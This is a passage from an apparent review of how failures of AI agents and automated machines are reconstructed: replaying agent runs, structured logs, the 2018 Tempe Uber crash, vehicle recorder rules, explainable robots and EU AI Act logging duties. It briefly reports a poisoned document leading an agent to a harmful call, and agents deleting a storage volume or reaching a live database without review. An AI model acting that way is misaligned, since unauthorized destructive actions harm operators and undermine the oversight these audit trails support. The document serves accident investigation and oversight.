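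A single diagnosis is less reliable than these averages suggest. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. An investigator should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay each distinct one.

In TraceElephant, replay helped much less. Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun the system from a suspected step to check its hypothesis, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. That is six more correct answers in 220 failures, which they describe as a 10% improvement. The reruns were limited to single-step checks. Answers were also still scored against the annotators' label, so choosing a different step counted as wrong even if a change there could have rescued the run.

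The claim in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) seems right for causes, but replaying a run with one step changed can't settle who was responsible. Replays would show that the vol-7 deletion would not have happened if the agent had checked for recent writes, if the engineer had refused, or if the tool had not added the force option. To assign responsibility among the three, an auditor has to know whose job it was to check.

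A model that diagnoses failed runs well afterward may not supervise live runs well. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch the same failing runs live, with one chance to replace an action. GPT-6.1 Sol's average effect fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, partly because it often used that chance early to make the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant change.

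### Obstacles to replay in live systems

The simulated back office was deterministic, so Canale and Soulis could repeat every recorded action and confirm that each result matched the original byte for byte. Few live systems allow this, so Yeh and colleagues consider replay impractical in most cases.

Outside services are the first obstacle to replaying a run. Up to the changed step, the replay can use the results the recorder saved. After that, the agent may make a request that has no recorded result. A live service would return today's data and might also carry out the request, so the agent could send a second email or delete another volume. To replay the vol-7 run properly, the shop would need an isolated copy of its storage as it was at about 02:09.

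A replay also tests a different agent if the provider has updated or withdrawn the model version that ran and the operator has no copy of its weights.

An unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. This often happens even when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model's software picks each token, is set to zero so that it always picks the most probable one. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a server adds numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked. The two runs then continue from different contexts and may diverge further.

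Investigators can compare success rates over many continuations instead of trying to reproduce one run exactly. Five continuations per action is a small sample for a single incident. If the corrected action succeeds three times in five and the original succeeds once, a gap at least that large in the correction's favor would appear about a quarter of the time even if the correction had no effect.

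An investigator can test a suspected step by editing only the context at that step and sampling the model's next action, without needing a copy of the outside world. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this test because full reruns are costly and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. The test can show whether the runbook influenced the choice of vol-7, but not whether the rest of the run would have gone well.

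Researchers also use replay to create failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only errors that turned success into failure. Its labels therefore rest on an experiment instead of an annotator's opinion, and there are enough of them to train on. But injected errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own, so a tool that does well on them still needs testing on natural failures.

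### Searching and reading the records

Investigators also need to find the records relevant to a suspected step. The main evidence that structured fields help is the Flight Recorder's query test. Its text search for safety checks had a precision (the share of returned records that are correct) of 0.013, compared with 1.0 for the lookup by field.

The comparison was uneven because the lookup specified the exact rule, destructive_command_check, while the text search looked for any mention of "policy_eval" or "guardrail". If the plain log contained the rule's name, a search for that name might have done nearly as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the gain came from the query software.

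Structured records had a clearer advantage for tracing how events were connected. In one scenario, a poisoned document led through several steps to a harmful call. The plain logs stored no links between events, so the text search recovered none of that chain, and a better search term would not have helped. The structured records yielded the whole chain.

Much less is known about how well people read these traces. The agreement of 0.64 on TraceElephant's steps came from experts labelling a benchmark at their own pace, not from engineers with a broken system. People seem to agree more readily about the kind of failure than about its location. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators reached an agreement of 0.929 when they sorted failed coding runs by what was to blame, such as the agent or a defect in the task. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 against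 the annotators. The two studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, so the size of the gap between 0.64 and 0.929 means little.

Yeh and colleagues say that an expert may need hours to trace a single failed run by hand. A model that identifies the right step a third or half of the time could still save much of that work by suggesting where to start. An auditor's report needs firmer support than the model's answer, such as a replay or a record showing which rule was broken.

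## Recorders and explanations in vehicles, robots and industrial plant

After a software failure, engineers can sometimes restore the system to its earlier state and run the agent again. Investigators of physical accidents can't do this with a street or a chemical reactor, so they depend even more on what the equipment recorded at the time. They also face several problems that are rare or mild in software.

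### What changes when decisions move machinery

A software agent receives most of its context as text, which a recorder can store in full, but a self-driving car receives continuous streams from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Storing all this data is expensive, so a designer may keep only the software's interpretation ("bicycle ahead") or only the resulting command ("slow down"). An investigator then can't check the software's interpretation against the original sensor data.

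Timing is also much tighter. A controller that updates ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, far too many to keep an eight-field record of each. The order of events can also depend on milliseconds. If a valve's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the controller's, the combined log may show the valve closing before the controller sent the command.

Many machines have safety interlocks, separate and usually simple devices that force the equipment into a safe state whatever the controller commands. For example, an interlock might cut the power to a heater when the pressure gets too high. A record of the command therefore isn't enough to show what the machine did. Investigators also need the state of the interlock and a measurement of the result, just as the shop needed the executed command as well as the proposed one to explain the deletion of vol-7.

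Many controllers aren't language models. Some apply a fixed formula that an engineer can read. Others are small neural networks that turn sensor readings directly into motor commands and leave no reasoning trace.

### The Tempe collision, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving software had been controlling the car for about 19 minutes, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

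The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of such objects, such as following a lane. The car's recorded classifications of the pedestrian were:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
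| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
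| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |

The car detected the pedestrian in time, from more than 100 metres away, but its software discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each change erased the evidence that she was moving sideways, and the software started again by treating her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Uber acted on this finding by changing the software to keep an object's history after a reclassification.

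Uber also deliberately suppressed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

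This rule probably mattered less than the discarded history, although it looks terrible in the log. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that increasing the braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car would still have hit her, but her injuries could have been less severe.

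Investigators could tell why the car slowed before impact because it had recorded its plans as well as its movements. Its speed fell from 44.8 mph to 40.5 mph between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact because the software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. In a record of speed alone, this would have looked like a response to the pedestrian.

The classifications don't show why the software took a person with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. But the same report says the software could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, and might then predict that they would cross. The design therefore explains the wrong prediction better than the wrong classification. To explain the classification, an engineer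 would have to run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and examine what changed its output.

The driving data also contained little about the operator. A separate camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. The operator had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their overreliance on automation as contributing factors. Investigators had to examine the company as well as the car to find Uber's failings.

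Uber supplied the driving data and sensor playback, so investigators relied partly on the company they were investigating. The NTSB compared the car's movements in Uber's data with records from Volvo's control modules and found them consistent, but those modules had no comparable record of how Uber's system classified objects.

The recordings also could not show what would have happened with a different design. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real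 system might have done worse, but the result is good evidence that Uber had disabled a valuable protection.

### What Regulation 157 records

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering practice for recorders in automated vehicles, points out that when no human is driving, the automated system may hold the only account of a collision. UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation to require such a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and requires the driver to take over when asked.

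The recorder logs events such as:

- the driver activating, overriding or switching off the system
- the system asking the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond
- a detected collision or a severe failure

Each entry gives the event type, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time, which need only be accurate to within one second. These entries work well for determining whether the driver or the system was in control, but they omit what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, and what the software planned to do.

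If the car in Tempe had carried only this recorder, investigators would have known that the system was active and that the operator grabbed the wheel at about the moment of the collision. They could not have told whether she did so before or after the impact, because the two events were 0.02 seconds apart and the timestamps would have been too coarse. They also would have had none of the classifications.

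An ordinary event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around a crash, would have added some detail. But the EU definition of these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes audio and video, and the speed data could have given the false impression that the car had slowed for the pedestrian.

### The newer UN rules and their status

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for cars that drive without relying on a human driver. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect through each country's own rules, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is still a draft. The official notice to member countries, dated 30 July, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will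 become binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

Both texts require a recorder, an audited safety management system and continued monitoring of cars on the road. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the drafts rely more on the management system, the monitoring and the manufacturer's own safety case than on tests with fixed pass marks. This makes the recorder more important, because regulators will need its data to check whether cars are as safe in traffic as the safety case claims.

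Like the recorder under Regulation 157, the new one keeps time-stamped events, but it also keeps continuous data from around a trigger such as a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in May would make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a revised version that month. In Tempe, a 7-second window would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the collision, but not the operator's 23 glances at the console in the previous three minutes.

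Investigators also need the software's interpretation of those images. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the group drafting the recorder rules had approved a definition of "detected objects" by February but had not settled whether the storage must survive a fire. To explain another collision like the one in Tempe, investigators would need a record of every change in an object's classification and predicted path. The last classification in Tempe, a bicycle in the car's lane, was nearly correct, so it would not explain the collision on its own.

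A recorder that saves data only when triggered may miss a crash. In Tempe, the car lost only about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after impact, and its airbags did not deploy. Volvo's restraint system counted a loss of 7 mph in one second as a sudden deceleration, so a recorder that relied on that trigger alone would have saved nothing. The problem is worse for lorries. Manufacturers and suppliers argue in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that existing triggers for heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash, and that the sudden-deceleration trigger goes off too often for its data to be kept for several months. They propose combining a collision detector with a new, independent trigger.

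CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, also warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that retaining non-essential data would needlessly raise storage costs. The objection is reasonable for months of video, but a few seconds of classifications take up very little space.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is draft guidance on the new rules, describes a requirement that the data be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether it is stored in the car or elsewhere. An investigator could then read the recorder without asking the manufacturer for a playback, at least if the data were in the car.

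### An "ethical black box" for robots

Most robots have no equivalent of these vehicle rules. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could establish why the robot acted as it did. Recording internal states is essential because a care robot's sensor data might show that a person had fallen, but only its internal state would show whether it recognised the fall and decided not to call for help.

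IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, for example, a robot can explain its most recent activity on request, and at level 4 it can explain what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for any particular robot, so a buyer learns little from a manufacturer's claim to comply with it unless the manufacturer also gives the level reached for each group.

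### Agents that choose from explicit beliefs

A designer can also build a robot so that the reasons for its choices are readable. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores statements about the world (beliefs), long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions). It selects from plans that engineers have written in advance, each with conditions for its use. The selected plan and the beliefs that triggered it cause the choice, so an explanation that reports them is faithful, unlike many accounts that language models give of their own choices.

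*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this to robots for places such as nuclear sites, in a design that the team had not yet built. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, while machine learning handles narrower tasks such as recognising objects in images. All information passes through a "central executive", which contains the agent and a program called the explainer. Two components may communicate directly to avoid delays, but only if the central executive receives the same information at the same time.

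Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. On its way to waypoint B, the rover's sensors report something in the way, and it goes to waypoint C instead. The steps that support an explanation are:

1. The sensor software sends its output to the central executive.
2. The agent turns this into the belief that an obstacle lies between A and B.
3. The belief triggers the plan for avoiding collisions, and the agent selects C.
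4. An operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B.
5. The explainer retrieves the belief and the rule against collisions, and can add the camera image so that the operator can check for an obstacle.

The explainer can also answer questions about actions the rover won't take. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the agent tries out the instruction without moving the rover and finds that X is too close to a waste drum. The explainer then reports the rule that blocked the instruction. An inspector could check many safety rules this way before the rover enters the store. For some BDI languages, engineers can also use a program to check every possible run of the agent's code against a rule.

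These methods verify the agent's choices given its beliefs, but the beliefs may be false. A BDI agent in the Uber car, using the same object classifier, might have explained that it kept going because a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. The explanation would have accurately reported what the agent believed, even though the belief was false. The camera image in step 5 is therefore the most important part of the explanation when the fault is in the perception software.

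### Do people benefit from these explanations?

A complete explanation can contain far more than the listener wants. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, illustrates this with an agent that fetches coffee. The agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, it gives six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
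- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

A contrastive question asks why the agent did one thing instead of another. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program drops every reason that applies equally to both. The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

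Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Of 161 responses, Winikoff excluded 30 for failing attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
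| Which explanation did people prefer? | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two |
| Which did they rate as better quality? | No significant difference |
| Which led to more trust? | Contrastive, for both machines (medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, against 3.0 and 3.17) |
| Which made them feel they understood the system better? | Contrastive, in one scenario out of six |
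| Which made them more confident that the machine acted correctly? | Contrastive, in two scenarios out of six |
| Did explanations raise trust compared with none? | No significant difference |

The result for understanding could easily be due to chance, because six independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one significant result at the usual threshold about a quarter of the time. The result for trust is stronger because it appeared for both machines. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex.

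The contrast also has to match the listener's question. In one pancake scenario, the program explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to toss it. Letting the user name the alternative would avoid this mismatch.

An auditor should be careful with the findings on trust, because the machines in this study behaved properly and more trust was therefore appropriate. The study did not test whether an explanation helps people notice that a machine has done something wrong, which is what an investigator needs. An earlier study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, is closer to that question. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding, but they made people better at assigning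 accountability for a collision or near miss.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes an agent that schedules nurses and incurs a penalty for each rule it breaks. Putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7 penalty points, 5 for understaffing and 2 for the missing nurses. To explain a choice by contrast, the program calculates what would have happened without it and reports the rules that the alternative would have broken. This method wouldn't work for a neural network with no explicit rules or penalties.

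### Turning a learned controller into a decision tree

Engineers can sometimes replace a neural network with a model that people can read. One method is to distill the network into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the tank more than 80% full?" that ends in an action. They run the trained network in a simulator, record its action in each state, and fit a tree that predicts those actions. Then they run the tree. Its mistakes lead it into states the network never visited, so they compute the network's action in those states, add the results to the data, and fit the tree again.

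In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama improved this process by giving more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. They extracted a tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart and proved that it would keep the pole stable, which would have been much harder to prove for the network.

The tree often performs worse than the network. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) measured the loss of accuracy on recognising handwritten digits, a simpler task than controlling a machine. The network classified 99.21% of the digits correctly and the distilled tree 96.76%, so the tree made about four times as many errors. A tree trained without the network's help scored 94.45%. The distilled tree was also harder to read than the tank example because each question combined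 many pixels.

Operators benefit most if the tree controls the machine, because then its branches are the real reasons for each action. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. With 98% agreement and ten decisions a second, they would disagree about once every five seconds. Disagreements may also be more common in unusual conditions, which are often the ones an investigator has to explain.

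### Guidance for operational technology

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's rules for AI in products.

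The guidance treats a lack of explainability as a practical risk because engineers who can't tell why a model made a decision will take longer to correct errors and restore the plant. It recommends interpretable models or explanation tools where possible, but says it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial use. The German grid experiment gives reason to doubt that they are, since language models gave plausible explanations of an agent's response to false demand readings. The guidance also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, which would help more in that case.

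The agencies want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps. The AI should also have its own identity in the log, distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator may see that "operator 3" changed a setpoint but be unable to tell whether a person or a model did it. When the AI controls equipment directly, operators should also log the interlock's state and the measured effect, because the interlock may have overridden the AI's command.

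CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They expect smaller predictive models to run close to the equipment, and language models to run mainly in business networks on data exported from the plant. They also recommend sending data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. This would also help auditors, since fewer routes into the plant mean fewer places where an action could go unrecorded.

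The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. But a person is only a safeguard if they are paying attention and have time to act. Uber's car had a person in the driver's seat, but the software alerted them only 0.2 seconds before impact. The guidance's other protection is an automatic switch to conventional control when the AI's output passes a safety threshold, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A plant that uses this protection should log each switch and its cause, much as Regulation 157 requires when control passes from a car back to its driver.

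## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The guidance on operational technology is voluntary, and the UN rules apply only to vehicles. The EU's 2024 AI Act is binding and covers many more kinds of AI. Its logging duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk, and it divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Most agents that change ordinary software fall outside these duties, and so do some systems that control dangerous machines.

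### Which engineering uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Its main entry for engineers covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system is also high-risk if it is either a product regulated under Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

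In 2026 an EU regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, but a system whose failure would endanger people still does. A water utility therefore can't exempt a pump-scheduling agent just by calling it an efficiency tool, and has to consider whether people would be endangered if the agent set the wrong pressure.

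It is less clear whether a danger to property is enough. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to the safety of "people or property", while Orrick mentions only people.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Coding agent on a platform such as Replit's | Not normally high-risk |
| Agent that manages an online shop's storage | Not normally high-risk |
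| Safety system that monitors pressure in a public water supply | High-risk under Annex III |
| Agent that schedules the same utility's pumps to save electricity | High-risk if its failure would endanger people |
| AI safety component of a lift that needs outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I |
| AI in an industrial robot or other machinery | Machinery law applies instead |
| Driving software in a car | Vehicle law applies instead |

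Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general coding agent is not usually high-risk as sold. But if a utility connects that agent to its pressure controls, the utility has changed the agent's purpose, and Article 25 can make the utility the provider. The utility would then have to meet a provider's duties for a system whose model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

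Machinery was high-risk in the original Act under Section A of Annex I. The Omnibus moved it to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. The Act's logging articles do not apply directly to products in that section. According to the Parliament's summary, machinery only has to comply with its own safety law, which must ensure equivalent protection.

The 2023 text of the Machinery Regulation still covers control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and to keep those data for a year. This requirement is more specific than anything the AI Act requires of most high-risk systems. However, the data serve only to show a national authority that the machine conforms to the regulation, so an injured worker's lawyer might have trouble getting them.

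### When the duties begin

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI embedded in products that remain in Section A of Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

Orrick explains that if a provider put an Annex III system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

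A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older agents, because their providers may never have carried out such an assessment, which leaves nothing to compare a change with. An agent's vendor may also replace the underlying model several times a year. The definition doesn't make clear whether any of these replacements would bring an old agent under the law, though it would be odd if none did.

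### What the Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help with three things:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

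Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Some compliance guides, including BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, wrongly present this list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

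For all other systems, the provider has to work out what to record from the purposes of the logs. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, approvals or the documents an agent retrieved, and it does not require reasoning traces, hash chains, signatures or a copy held by an outsider.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only the logs under their control. When an agent is built on a hosted model, the company that runs the model may be neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. If that company does not share the model's raw reasoning, the provider and deployer cannot retain it.

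### A right to explanation that excludes infrastructure

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

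Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure from the right to an explanation and does not cover the products in Annex I, so the right applies to none of the engineering uses in the table above. A household that lost its gas because an AI safety system closed a valve could not use the article to request an explanation, although a job applicant rejected with the help of an AI system could.

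Even where the right applies, it doesn't require an account of the model's internal activity. A deployer could probably answer most requests from a record of the input, the policy applied and the name of whoever made the final decision. Answering from a log that served only the three purposes in Article 12 would be harder.

### Two unfinished standards

Once the European Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers can then use such a standard to show that they comply with Article 12. Orrick reports that difficulties with technical standards contributed to the delay in the Act's dates.

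*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the roles of two standards on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, provides the technical specification. prEN 18229-1, a European standard, fits that specification into the regulatory framework and has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. It also makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 mandatory for anyone who follows the European standard.

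ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard were both unfinished when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026, and neither appears to have come out since. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, still lists it as a project, with only the previous draft on sale. The European standard is further behind. Its draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. That would give providers six months before the first logging duties begin, minus the time the Commission takes to cite the standard.

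The drafts leave most choices to the provider. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the international standard that went to a vote in late 2025, the provider chooses which events to log according to risk. The technical documentation must justify the selection criteria, the accuracy of any timestamps and the limits set by storage or privacy, and must specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor can therefore at least see why a field is missing. But the draft only recommends timestamps, and it requires links between events only where they are feasible, relevant and necessary to manage risk.

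The draft mostly requires logs to record errors. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft by the German engineering association VDE, lists error codes, failed operations, retries, escalations and recovery steps. These records would have been of limited help with the deletion of vol-7, which succeeded and produced no error. VDE also says the draft sets no fixed format, so two compliant logs could be hard to compare.

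ISO/IEC's draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. But if they add a field after an accident, earlier records will still lack that data.

CEN's draft suits agents better in one respect. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a provider could log an approval that never arrived or a check that an agent skipped. It also goes further than the Act on retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

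However, its definition of harm includes damage to property or critical infrastructure only when that damage can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights. A provider that chose its events by this definition could reasonably ignore the deletion of a database of shop orders, however much the deletion cost.

### The Singapore Consensus and the FINOS control

Guidance written specifically for agents is more demanding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and one of its ten principles is auditability. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The principle is not law, and it assigns the work as follows:

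- Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. They also build an interface that lets users inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, make it tamper-evident, and set up monitoring and alerts.
- Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

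This split is mostly practical, since only a developer can record a rejected plan and only a deployer knows which actions are dangerous in its own plant. Leaving tamper-evidence to the deployer is riskier, because the deployer may have the most to hide after an accident. The duty on the orchestrator also depends on there being one, and when an agent finds another company's agent during a run and delegates a task to it, there may be no single operator in charge of both.

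Bengio and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. They cite Article 12 as an example, but automatic logging is the only one of these features it clearly requires. They also cite a Chinese framework under which operators of large-model services keep logs of system and user activity, a similarly general duty.

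FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a more detailed scheme. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* divides record-keeping into four tiers according to the stakes:

- Tier 0 keeps only basic security logs and relies on human oversight.
- Tier 1 records inputs, tool calls and outcomes, which is enough to establish what happened but not why.
- Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call.
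- Tier 3 adds fuller context, real-time monitoring and cryptographic protection.

FINOS suggests Tier 0 for uses such as software development with code review. Tier 0 may be fine for an agent that only proposes code, because the reviewer sees each change before it takes effect. It would have been a bad choice for the Replit agent, which could reach a live database without review.

FINOS also says Tier 3 satisfies Article 12(1), and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems under Annex III. Its position on Tier 1 seems stricter than the law. A system that automatically recorded every input, tool call and outcome might well serve the purposes in Article 12, which doesn't require a system to record why it acted. FINOS acknowledges that companies using models with hidden reasoning can't fully reach Tier 3. If the Act required Tier 3, many agents built on the leading hosted models could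 not lawfully do high-risk work, and nothing in Article 12 suggests that lawmakers intended this.

FINOS is more convincing on who should be able to check a log. It argues that logs that only the operator can produce or vouch for "satisfy the form of Article 12 record-keeping but weaken its purpose". An auditor, a deployer or an authority should be able to verify the records without privileged access to the provider's systems. To allow this, FINOS recommends hash chains, signed segments or digests in a public log.

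### From a compliant log to a reconstructed decision

Suppose a water utility has a high-risk agent that keeps pressure within safe limits. At 03:10 the agent closes a valve, and a hospital loses its water. The log records the pressure readings, the valve command, the time and the agent's version, and shows no errors.

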